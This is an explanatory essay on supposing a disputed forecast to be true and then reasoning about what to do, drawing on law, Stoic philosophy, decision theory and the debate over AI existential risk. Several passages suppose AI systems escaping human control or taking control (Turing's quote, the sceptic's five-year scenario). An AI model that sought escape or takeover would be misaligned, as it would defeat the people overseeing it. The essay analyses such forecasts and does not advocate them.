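# Supposing a catastrophe forecast is true before asking what to do

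## What does it mean to suppose a forecast is true and then ask what to do?

Conditional framing is a way of arguing about what to do when people disagree about what will happen. They suppose that a disputed forecast is true, then ask what they should do if it is. The method is often used in the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People who fear the catastrophe use it, as do people who doubt it and some philosophers who grant the danger but reach conclusions that neither group expected.

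Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave an early example in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He assumed "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines were a genuine possibility, then asked what building them would bring. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) quotes his answer that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing drew a further forecast from the first, but left open what anyone ought to do about it.

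In a smaller example, a hydrologist forecasts that the river will flood a town this winter, and half the town council doesn't believe it. The forecast is the *premise*. The councillors agree to suppose it, which means that for an hour they reason as though the flood were coming, without changing their minds about whether it is. Then somebody asks a normative question, a question about what people ought to do: if the flood is coming, should the town empty the hospital on the river bank? If they all answer yes, they have agreed on a *conditional norm*, a claim of the form "if the forecast is true, we ought to do X". They haven't yet agreed to move any patients. That requires another step, *detachment*, which takes them from the conditional norm to the plain claim "we ought to empty the hospital".

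Logicians write the conditional norm as OB(q/p), meaning "if p, then it ought to be that q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives a rule for the last step, called factual detachment, which lets us conclude from p and OB(q/p) that it ought to be that q. The rule requires p itself as a premise, which councillors who have only supposed p don't have, however firmly they agree about the hospital.

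Supposing something is different from believing it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that when two people argue over "if p, will q?" and are both unsure whether p is true, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. The philosophy paper *Tenable conditionals* illustrates the idea with the Kennedy assassination. Someone who is sure that Oswald shot Kennedy can still suppose that he didn't, and will then be very confident that somebody else did.

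A person's *credence* in the premise is how probable they actually think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A councillor who gives the flood one chance in five has a credence of 0.2. During the argument, the councillor reasons as if it were 1. When the council votes on the money, the councillor goes back to using 0.2.

The forecasts at issue in the AI debate mostly concern *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The definition includes futures where people survive but can never recover what they lost. A town that wrongly doubts a flood forecast can prepare better for the next flood, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do better. This is one reason people want to argue about the response while the forecast is still in dispute.

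### The demurrer

The clearest model for this is the demurrer, an objection, usually from a defendant, that the other side has no case in law even if every fact it alleges is true. The court takes the alleged facts as given and asks only whether they would support the claim.

The best-known example is a lawsuit over a bottle of ginger beer. Lord Macmillan sets out Mrs Donoghue's allegations in *M'Alister or Donoghue (pauper) v. David Stevenson*. On an August evening in 1928, she alleged, a friend bought her ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley. The bottle was made of dark, opaque glass. She had already drunk some of the ginger beer when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson. Stevenson entered a plea to relevancy, the Scottish equivalent of a demurrer (Henderson Chambers, *The snail that never was*,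 2022). For the purpose of the plea, he took her whole story as true and argued that it still did not make him legally liable to her.

The dispute reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*, Lord Atkin said the only question was whether Donoghue's allegations "if true disclose a cause of action". To answer it, he assumed that Stevenson had been careless, which was a question of fact. In 1932 the Lords found for Donoghue, holding that a manufacturer in that position owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care.

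*Snail trail* (Patten, 2012) points out that we will never know whether there was a snail, because no court ever tried the facts. Stevenson died that November, before any evidence was heard, and the parties settled. So what Patten calls the most famous case in the common law world decided only what would follow in law if Donoghue's story were true. The ruling was still useful, because manufacturers across the country then knew their legal position. But to get damages, Donoghue had to prove her story, which would have let a court detach the conclusion from the "if".

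A defendant gives up very little by demurring. CALI's *Demurrers and Judgments on the Pleadings* notes that in American practice a defendant can demur and still file an answer denying the facts afterwards. The defendant therefore concedes the facts only for the duration of the argument. Likewise, a sceptic outside court who says "suppose you're right about AI" should not be taken to have admitted anything that an opponent can quote back later.

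A demurrer can end a case only if it succeeds. In *Jamieson v Jamieson*, a Scottish case of 1952, Lord Reid reasoned that if a case must fail even when its facts are proved, the court should spare everyone a "fruitless inquiry into the facts". If the demurrer fails, the parties go on to argue about the facts, which now matter a great deal. Arguments about catastrophe work the same way. If a proposal would be wrong even if the forecast were true, then unless somebody has another reason for the proposal, the dispute over the forecast has no further bearing on it. But if the proposal would be right if the forecast were true, everyone still has to consider whether the forecast is true.

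People also get the exercise wrong by disputing the forecast they were asked to suppose is true. A defendant without a lawyer made a similar mistake in *Lohre v Ariza*, an eviction case in California's Calaveras County Superior Court. The defendant filed a motion arguing, in part, that the landlord had not properly served the notice to quit. The judge chose to treat the motion as a demurrer and overruled it, because a demurrer takes the pleaded facts as true "no matter how improbable", and whether somebody served a notice is a matter for trial. In debates about AI, people asked what governments should do if advanced AI systems will escape human control often reply that the systems won't escape, which may be correct but doesn't answer the question.

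Courts limit what they will suppose to be true. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. et al. v. Twombly et al* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had conspired not to compete with one another. The justices took the factual allegations as true but dismissed the complaint, because the companies might well have behaved alike without any agreement, and the word "conspiracy" added no facts. The subscribers had to get their claim from "conceivable to plausible", partly because a claim that survives this stage can commit the defendants to a very expensive search for evidence. In conditional framing, the premise should likewise consist of facts and leave out the contested conclusion. A listener may also reasonably want some grounds before supposing something, if doing so will lead to a lot of expense.

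The comparison fails in one respect, because people arguing about the end of the world have no agreed code like the law that binds both sides when a judge rules on a demurrer. They can therefore grant every fact and still disagree about what anyone ought to do.

### Russell's question

Decades after Turing, Russell put a similar question to his fellow AI researchers: "What if you succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, he traces it to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent scholars, "What follows if everyone agrees with you?" The panellists, who had been more interested in combat than in truth, are at a loss. Russell and Peter Norvig called the final section of their 1995 AI textbook "What If We Do Succeed?" It pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In 2022 Russell still found that the AI literature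 seldom considered the question.

Russell's wording is shrewd, because a sceptic can call a prophet's forecast too far-fetched to suppose, but AI researchers can't so easily say that about the success of AI research when their job is to bring it about. He asks people to suppose only that the research succeeds, meaning that it produces machines at or above the human level. He has to argue separately that success would lead to catastrophe.

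In a 2013 talk at a London gallery, Russell gave a more vivid version, in which a superior alien civilization sends notice that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" was too weak a word for how people would react, and that "underwhelming" began to describe how they were reacting to the prospect of superintelligent AI. This contrast doesn't show that anyone is inconsistent, because the imaginary message establishes that the aliens are coming and roughly when, and nobody has received a message like that about AI. Someone who would panic about the aliens but shrugs at AI may just think superintelligent AI is unlikely to arrive.

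### Four uses

People suppose forecasts for different purposes, and the purpose decides how much anyone has to believe.

People sometimes suppose a forecast is true only to show that a question is worth investigating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in *Letter from Utopia*, said that one aim of his book *Superintelligence* was to point out that if AI research achieved its original ambition, that would arguably be the most important event in human history. A reader can accept this and still think success unlikely. Bostrom only needs the reader to think the chance is more than negligible, because having a few people study the question takes few resources.

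A critic can also say "even if you are right", conceding the premise to show that the opponent's policy doesn't follow from it. This is a demurrer in the strict sense. Laizure's *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?* describes a company that faced an injunction under North Carolina's animal-protection law. The company argued that even if everything in the complaint was true, the law did not cover a business that raises animals for food, and two courts agreed. Someone who opposes a national ban on advanced AI argues the same way when they grant that the technology is dangerous but reply that a ban would only shift the work abroad. They can make this argument even if they think there is no danger.

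Supposing a forecast is true can also mean planning for a contingency. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, told an audience of safety researchers that they had to plan for AI systems beyond human capabilities even though they might disagree about when these would arrive. As a fallback, he suggested that if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff", it could keep a very constrained kind of system whose only job is to pick the next valid step in a mathematical proof. People can see the point of preparing this fallback without expecting a catastrophe. They need only think one likely enough to justify preparing, and people who disagree about the odds can sometimes promise in advance what they will do if a stated danger sign appears.

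Finally, some people suppose a forecast is true in order to argue that it is false, or that whoever holds it is insincere. They draw an extreme conclusion from the forecast and reason backwards from it. For example, a critic might say that if you really thought we'd all be dead in ten years, you would have stopped paying into your pension, and since you haven't, you don't really think so.

One sentence can serve several of these purposes. "If AI is about to outstrip us, governments should stop it now" could come from a campaigner, from a civil servant drafting an emergency plan, or from a sceptic who finds the idea of stopping AI absurd and wants the listener to agree. Many quarrels start when the listener mistakes the speaker's purpose.

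### What the method promises

People hope conditional framing will let them examine a factual disagreement separately from a moral one, since the two tend to get mixed together. Near the end of *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing turned from the rational arguments about machine thought to the irrational ones. He thought many people opposed the idea "simply because they do not like the idea". A machine that could think might think better than we do, he went on, and "then where should we be?" The people he had in mind were inferring "that can't happen" from "that would be dreadful". Supposing for a while that a forecast is true removes the motive for this inference, because it commits nobody to believing the forecast.

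The method can also help diagnose a disagreement. If one person wants to halt advanced AI research and another wants it to continue, both can suppose that AI will escape human control. If the second person now wants a halt as well, they were disagreeing about the forecast, and they can look for evidence. If the second person would still continue, more evidence about the forecast won't settle their disagreement. It also helps to ask the first person to suppose that AI will stay under control, because some people would still want the halt, for example to protect jobs or because they distrust the companies.

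People who suppose the forecast is true may still disagree about what to do, and their disagreement needn't be moral. Someone who would carry on developing the technology may care about human survival as much as anybody, but think that a halt would fail or would hand the technology to a worse government. These are factual claims too, about the remedy rather than the danger, and supposing the forecast is true doesn't settle them.

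## What exactly is being supposed?

The councillors who suppose that a flood is coming can sensibly discuss emptying the hospital. Then one of them proposes raising the river bank to keep the town dry. A colleague objects that they agreed to suppose the river will flood the town, which means that either nobody raises the bank or the bank fails. The colleague is right, because the proposer has switched to a different premise, that the river will flood the town unless somebody stops it.

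People who say "suppose the forecast is true" can mean four different things:

| What people suppose | In the town | In the AI debate | What they can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event will happen | The river will flood the town this winter | AI will wipe out humanity | How to cope with the event, if anyone survives it |
| The event has a certain probability | The chance of a flood is one in five | The chance that AI wipes out humanity is 10% | How much to spend on lowering the risk or insuring against it |
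| The event will happen if somebody builds a certain thing | The river will flood the town if a developer builds on the marsh upstream | AI will wipe out humanity if anyone builds a superhuman system with today's methods | Whether to build it, and whether to stop others |
| The event will happen unless we act | The river will flood the town unless the council raises the bank | AI will wipe out humanity unless governments step in | Whether to act, and how |

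When people suppose that an event will happen, their remaining choices depend on how much of the harm the supposition includes. If the councillors suppose only that the river will rise over its bank, they can still save the patients, but if they suppose that forty patients will drown, any plan that worked would contradict the supposition. A forecast of human extinction already includes the harm, so people who suppose it unconditionally can discuss little except how to spend the years that remain. So when somebody says "if AI is going to kill us all, we should stop building it", a fair listener takes them to mean that AI will kill us all if we keep building it.

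A probability is ambiguous until the forecaster explains what she has assumed about other people's behaviour. Perhaps the hydrologist said one in five because she expected the council to raise the bank, as it usually does. If the councillors take her figure as the risk of doing nothing, and so leave the bank as it is, they will face a higher risk than she estimated. P(doom) is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who puts it at 10% may think AI is fairly safe, or may think it is extremely dangerous but that governments will probably intervene.

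Someone can accept that a superhuman system would kill everyone and still be relaxed because they think nobody will build one for a century. Accepting that catastrophe will come unless we act also doesn't mean accepting that action will work. A surgeon who says "you'll die unless we operate" may be right even if the patient dies during the operation.

### The idle argument

Supposing that a forecast is true can seem to make effort pointless, since nobody can prevent an event while supposing that it happens. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument, or the lazy argument. Cicero gives the example of a sick man in *de Fato*, a treatise on fate from 44 BC. According to the argument, the man will recover or not as fated, whether or not he calls a doctor, so calling one is useless. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing all their life. He also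 points out that the argument doesn't require fate, only that "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. The same argument can therefore be made about a forecast that people suppose is true.

The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that some outcomes happen only together with their causes, and he called such events co-fated. If Milo the wrestler is going to compete at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will compete whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, if the sick man is going to recover, it may be because he will call the doctor.

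The sceptic Carneades found a different flaw. He distinguished what makes a statement true from what causes an event, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains. If a patient gets treatment and recovers, "he will recover" was true all along, but the treatment cured him. Epicurus, and Aristotle on the usual interpretation, instead denied that such statements are true or false in advance. That reply doesn't help here, because someone who supposes a forecast has already granted that it is true.

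Suppose the sick man has a 90% chance of recovering with a doctor and a 30% chance without one. Calling the doctor triples his chance of recovering, but the fee looks wasted if he considers each outcome separately. If he is going to recover, he would rather recover for free, and if he is going to die, he would rather leave the money to his children. Comparing options outcome by outcome is sound only when the choice doesn't affect which outcome occurs. The council would make the same mistake if it reasoned that money spent on the bank is wasted whether or not the town floods.

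Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes are simple, meaning they will happen whatever anyone does. Everybody dies eventually, for example, with or without doctors. People who say somebody will build superhuman AI no matter what any one country decides are treating its arrival as simple. They may be right, but "somebody will build it" doesn't imply "somebody will build it whatever we do", so they need separate evidence for the stronger claim.

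Carneades thought Chrysippus's reply was inadequate, since the Stoics also believed that earlier causes fix everything people do. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the argument as a good objection to that belief. People can suppose a forecast is true without taking a side in this dispute, because they needn't suppose that anything fixed the future in advance.

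### Learning a fact and changing a fact

People who agree on the exact wording of a premise can still suppose it in two ways. To suppose something *indicatively* is to reason as if you had just learned it, including what it would imply about how it came about. To suppose it *subjunctively* is to change that one fact, hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on it, and work out the consequences. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) describes the changed fact as a "local miracle". The earlier conclusion that somebody else must have shot Kennedy came from supposing indicatively that Oswald didn't. If we suppose subjunctively that Oswald hadn't shot him, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

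Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, work through an example with numbers. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5%. If there is a fire, the alarm goes off with a probability of 98%. If there isn't, it goes off with a probability of 15%. When Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm is ringing, she asks what share of the ringing comes from fires:

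(0.005 × 0.98) / (0.005 × 0.98 + 0.995 × 0.15) ≈ 0.032

Her credence in a fire rises from 0.5% to 3.2%. When she supposes subjunctively that the alarm is ringing, she imagines that it went off by itself, and her credence in a fire stays at 0.5%. Either way, she is 98% confident that people will evacuate the building, because evacuation depends on the alarm, not on what set it off.

Philosophers call the indicative calculation *conditionalization*. The credence in X given S is the credence that X and S are both true, divided by the credence in S. For subjunctive supposition, the best-known rule is *imaging*, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976. It moves the probability of each possible world where S is false to the most similar world where S is true. The choice of rule matters to a total sceptic, whose credence in the catastrophe is exactly 0. The sceptic can't conditionalize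 on the catastrophe, because that would mean dividing by zero, but *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) points out that imaging still works.

In the AI debate, the two ways of supposing can lead to very different plans. Imagine a sceptic who thinks AI systems are far too limited to escape human control is asked to suppose that one will escape within five years. If they reason indicatively, they conclude that these systems are much more capable than they thought, and probably also good at persuading people, breaking into computers and much else. If they reason subjunctively, they still assume the system is limited but imagine that it escapes by a fluke, in which case somebody could probably switch it off. Two people can therefore agree to suppose the same sentence and still be baffled by each other's plans, because they are planning for different machines.

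People preparing for a forecast that might come true usually need to suppose it indicatively, because if it does come true, whatever made it true will be there as well. Philosophers disagree about which kind of supposition to use when judging an action. As Eva and colleagues explain, evidential decision theorists suppose indicatively that they take the action, and causal decision theorists suppose it subjunctively. Imagine that towns with high banks flood more often than others because the towns that build them are on dangerous rivers. If the council knew only that it was going to raise its bank, that would be evidence that its river is dangerous. But the council wants to know whether raising the bank would make the town safer, and it would. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the council already knows how dangerous its river is, so it learns nothing new about the river from its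 own decision.

### Garrabrant's example

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant found a case where indicative supposition distorts a forecast in a way that is easy to miss. People often ask when someone expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first". Garrabrant wrote *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* to make readers cringe at this question.

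In his example, a forecaster thinks that if nothing got in the way, AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same about a nuclear war that would wipe out humanity. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other. If she ignores the war, her median date for AGI is year 50, with AGI as likely to come before then as after.

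Now suppose that no war comes first. Write the date as a fraction *x* of the century. An AGI due at *x* arrives only if the war hasn't happened by then, and the chance of that is 1 − *x*. So an AGI due in year 10 has a 90% chance of beating the war, and one due in year 90 has a 10% chance. Given that no war comes first, the probability density of the AGI date is therefore proportional to 1 − *x*. The density must add up to 1 over the whole century, which makes it 2(1 − *x*). Adding it up from 0 to *x* gives the chance that AGI has arrived by then, 2*x* − *x*². The median is the point where this chance reaches one half:

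2*x* − *x*² = 1/2, so *x* = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

The median date is now about year 29. Garrabrant mistakenly gives 33, which is the mean of this distribution, but his point still holds. The forecaster's date has moved two decades earlier, though she has learned nothing about AI research. She has only excluded the futures in which AGI was slow enough for the war to come first.

The right date depends on what it is used for. Someone who leaves a sealed letter for people to open when AGI arrives should expect them to open it around year 29, if they ever do. Someone who wants to know how fast AI research is moving should use year 50. People answering the question may have either date in mind, so a survey that averages their answers mixes the two. The question also encourages people to plan around favourable assumptions.

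A reader of the post described an odder effect. Someone might expect a human to set foot on another planet in 50 years, unless a disaster causes a delay. As they imagine worse disasters, their expected date gets later, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The question excludes catastrophes, so the date then jumps earlier.

Garrabrant proposed replacing conditioning with a procedure that starts by drawing a possible future at random. If that future ends in war, the procedure replaces it with another in which neither war nor AGI has happened by the date of the war, and repeats this until AGI comes first. In his example, this restores the median of year 50. Another reader objected that the procedure has no clear meaning if the dates of war and AGI are linked, for instance because political developments affect both. This reader thought it would be simpler to ask people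 what they would predict about AGI if they left out the other dangers. That is a subjunctive supposition, and Garrabrant suspected that most people were already making it.

### Prophecies that are meant to fail

People who forecast a catastrophe usually hope to be wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be terribly unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things hadn't turned out so badly.

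Jonas is right if the prophecy was a warning, meaning a claim that the catastrophe would happen unless people acted. Averting the catastrophe doesn't refute that claim. But every false prophet can use the same excuse. If the council raises the bank and the town stays dry, the councillors can't tell from that alone whether the hydrologist saved the town or wasted its money. They would have to check how high the water rose against the new bank, or what happened to a similar town that ignored her.

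A public forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose that if the hydrologist announced no risk, nobody would prepare and the true chance of a flood would be 60%. The higher the chance she announces, the more people prepare, so that if she announces a chance *f*, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.5*f*. If she announces 60%, people prepare so well that the true chance is 30%. If she then corrects her figure to 30%, they relax and the true chance rises to 45%. But if she announces 40%, the true chance is also 40%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that a fixed point must exist whenever the true chance varies smoothly with the announced one. There may be none if people respond all at once. If the council raises the bank only when it hears 50% or more, and the bank cuts the chance from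 60% to 5%, then any figure the hydrologist announces will be wrong.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory of prophecy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, around fixed points. He worries that people fail to act on catastrophes they have every reason to expect. "We do not believe what we know," he writes in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. He blames the ordinary picture of time as a branching tree, which he calls "occurring time". On this picture, a prophet of doom only describes a branch that people can avoid, so the catastrophe never seems quite real. If people do avoid it, it still seems impossible, and their efforts look useless in retrospect.

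Dupuy retells a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders to show what he wants instead. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a death in the family. When people ask who has died, he tells them they have, in tomorrow's flood. That evening some of them come to help him build the ark, so that his words won't come true.

Dupuy's alternative is "projected time", in which the future is fixed and the prophet has to find a forecast that people will bring about by reacting to it. His model is French economic planning after the Second World War, which tried to describe a future attractive and credible enough that people would act to make it real. A forecast of catastrophe can't work in the same way, because if people believed it and acted to prevent the catastrophe, the forecast would be false. Dupuy's solution is to add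 the words "barring an accident". The catastrophe stays in the future as an accident with a tiny probability, ε. Deterrence then works with probability 1 − ε, and he insists that it works only because ε is greater than zero. If deterrence were perfect, there would be no catastrophe in the future to frighten anyone.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has objected that people may see how hard this doctrine is to apply and simply hope for good luck. They may also fall for the idle argument and treat a doom that sounds fixed as an excuse to do nothing. The scheme also seems unnecessary. A council that has raised its bank and knows that banks occasionally fail already has a reason to keep watching the river, and it can explain that reason in terms of ordinary branching time. Dupuy would answer that people don't feel the force of a mere possibility, but that is a psychological claim he could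 test without giving up the usual view of the future. A prophet who admits that he calls doom certain in order to prevent it also gives his listeners a good reason to discount what he says.

In a 2016 post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that prophets of doom tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. His examples of this *sleepwalk bias* include Marx's forecast of revolution and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that forecasters blur the difference between predictions, meaning what they would bet on, and warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. They have a motive to do this, because such a warning isn't very frightening if everyone knows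 that somebody will act.

Schubert's examples don't establish how common the bias is. One reader replied by citing the diplomats of 1914, the *Titanic*'s lifeboats and the 2008 financial crisis, all cases where people assumed that somebody competent would deal with the problem. Another noted that settling the matter would require a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to collect. Schubert lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent than other concerns. Conflicts may stop people from cooperating, or the problem may be technically harder than they thought. He names AGI as a disaster that may be hard to observe, and companies and countries racing to build it have an obvious reason not to cooperate. So his argument is less reassuring about AI than about the average disaster. He also cautions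 that optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too, if people relax because of them.

### Forecasts that allow for a response

The simplest remedy is to state the risk separately for each way that society might respond, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. The hydrologist who couldn't give a correct single figure can truthfully say that the chance of a flood is 60% without a higher bank and 5% with one. The council can't make either figure false by acting on it. It also learns how much the bank would reduce the risk, which it couldn't have learned even from a self-consistent forecast of 40%. The essay suggests that some of the huge disagreement over AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. Some expect strict regulation and heavy spending on safety, and others don't.

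MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports forecasts of this kind. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks up to 2030. If organizations and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

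A count like this can exaggerate what the efforts would achieve, since a risk that fell from 11% to 9% would no longer be counted. The survey also classed $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than human extinction. And "pragmatic efforts" covers so many measures that a legislator can't tell from the survey what any particular law would do. To estimate that, the experts would have to suppose that the law passes and estimate the risk again.

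## Does "if the forecast is true, we ought to act" show that we ought to act?

Once the councillors have settled what they are supposing, they may agree that if the flood is coming, they ought to empty the hospital. By the rule of factual detachment, if the flood is in fact coming, they ought to empty the hospital, even if they don't yet know it is coming. A puzzle about some trapped miners casts doubt on this step and shows how two sensible conditional norms can lead people to choose very badly when they don't know which one applies.

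### The miners

Ten miners are trapped in a mine that is about to flood. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water will go into the other and drown anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill, and only the miner lowest down will die.

| What the rescuers do | If the miners are in shaft A | If the miners are in shaft B |
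|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | Ten live | None live |
| Block shaft B | None live | Ten live |
| Block neither shaft | Nine live | Nine live |

The philosopher Derek Parfit used the case in an unpublished 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, and credited it to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), Kolodny and MacFarlane turned the case into a puzzle about logic.

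Let *p* be the rescuers' credence that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − *p*), and blocking neither saves nine for certain. If the rescuers have no idea where the miners are, *p* is 0.5 and a guess saves five on average. Blocking A saves more on average than blocking neither only if *p* is above 0.9. Even rescuers who are 80% sure that the miners are in A should leave both shafts open, because blocking A would save only eight on average. The threshold would be different with other stakes.

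Leaving both shafts open is a *hedge*, an option that isn't the best under any single supposition but does tolerably well under all of them. Kolodny and MacFarlane think it is the right choice here under most reasonable moral theories, including those that don't simply add up lives.

But the rescuers can also reason that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B. Every step sounds right, yet the conclusion contradicts what the rescuers have just worked out, which is that they ought to block neither.

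A shorter argument is even stranger. It isn't true that the rescuers ought to block shaft A. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block it. So the miners aren't in shaft A. The same reasoning would also show that they aren't in shaft B, and ethical reasoning alone can't establish where the miners are.

The longer argument uses *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Factual detachment is modus ponens applied to a conditional norm. The shorter argument uses *modus tollens*, which lets us infer that P is false from "if P, then Q" and "Q is false".

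### What "ought" might mean

One response is to deny that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. On the *objective* reading of "ought", people ought to do whatever would be best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. On this reading, the rescuers ought to block the shaft where the miners are. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this "ought" is useless to people making a decision. The rescuers are certain that leaving both shafts open isn't the best choice in light of all the facts, but it is still the right choice. Muñoz and Spencer write in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that philosophers now widely accept that people should sometimes do what they know to be objectively wrong.

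The rescuers also shouldn't simply do whatever will *probably* turn out to be best. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, in which case it would be best to speed straight through, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes. The driver therefore has to consider how much worse a crash would be than a short delay. A sceptic overlooks how bad a catastrophe would be when arguing that AI will probably not cause one, that if it won't, we ought to carry on, and that we therefore ought to carry on.

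On the *subjective* reading, people ought to do what is best given what they know. The rescuers then ought to block neither shaft. But the two conditional norms can't both be true, because the miners' location doesn't by itself change what the rescuers know. The rescuers can accept only the weaker claim that if they *know* the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block it.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the subjective reading can't make sense of advice. Suppose the rescuers tell an engineer, who knows the miners are in shaft A, that they ought to leave both shafts open. She replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." She seems to disagree with them and to be right. But if "ought" meant "best given what you know", her advice would be false and she would know it.

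Distinguishing a subjective sense of "ought" from an objective one doesn't explain the disagreement well. If the rescuers use the first and the engineer uses the second, they are talking past each other, and it's hard to see why she said "no". Two senses are also too few. Suppose the engineer doesn't know where the miners are, but can see that a clay wall will collapse and redirect the water, so that blocking shaft A is now the way to save nine for certain. She tells the rescuers that they ought to block it. She can't mean that this is best in light of all the facts, because wherever the miners are, another option would save all ten. She also can't mean that it is best given what the rescuers know, because they don't know about the wall. She would need a third sense of "ought", and an adviser with different information might need a fourth.

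Another repair moves "ought" to the front of the conditional, so that "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block it" becomes "we ought to make it true that if the miners are in shaft A, we block it". Philosophers call this the *wide-scope* reading because "ought" now covers the whole conditional. The original argument then fails, because "we ought to block shaft A" doesn't follow from the new version, even if we add that the miners are in shaft A.

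But Kolodny and MacFarlane rebuild the argument. On a standard theory, people ought to do something if they do it in all the ideal possibilities. The miners must be in either A or B, and in every ideal possibility the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in. It follows that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which is still the wrong answer.

### The information that "if" adds

Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens fails for conditionals like these. In their view, what people ought to do depends on a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to it. To judge whether the rescuers ought to block shaft A if the miners are there, we add the miners' location to what the rescuers know and then ask what they ought to do. They ought to block shaft A, so the conditional norm is true. Now suppose the miners are in shaft A but the rescuers don't know it. Both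 premises are true, but the conclusion that the rescuers ought to block shaft A is false, because given what they know, they ought to block neither shaft.

Few people will give up modus ponens to solve one puzzle, so Kolodny and MacFarlane point to an older counterexample that doesn't involve "ought". The philosopher Vann McGee used the 1980 US presidential election, in which two Republicans, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, ran against the Democrat Jimmy Carter. Just before the vote, it was true that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Anderson had almost no chance of beating Carter.

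If Kolodny and MacFarlane are right, a true forecast isn't enough to show that the council ought to act, even if it ought to act if the forecast is true. Suppose that moving the patients would kill a few of the frailest, and that the flood is coming but the council has good reason to think it isn't. If the flood is coming, the council ought to empty the hospital, and the flood is coming. But given what the council knows, it ought to leave the patients where they are.

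### Critics who keep modus ponens

In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2026) identifies two claims in Kolodny and MacFarlane's work. The first is that "ought" is relative to a body of information, and the second is that modus ponens fails in arguments that use words like "ought". Some critics accept the first claim but deny the second.

Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, keeps modus ponens by changing what it means for a conclusion to follow. In his logic, people who accept a premise add it to their information before they take the next step. Once the rescuers accept the premise "the miners are in shaft A", it is part of their information, and "we ought to block shaft A" follows. But adding information can make a true claim false. "It isn't true that we ought to block shaft A" is true while the rescuers don't know where the miners are, but stops being true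 once they suppose that the miners are in A. They therefore can't use it within that supposition, so modus tollens fails. Reasoning by cases fails too, because a conclusion that follows on each supposition needn't follow when the rescuers don't know which supposition is true.

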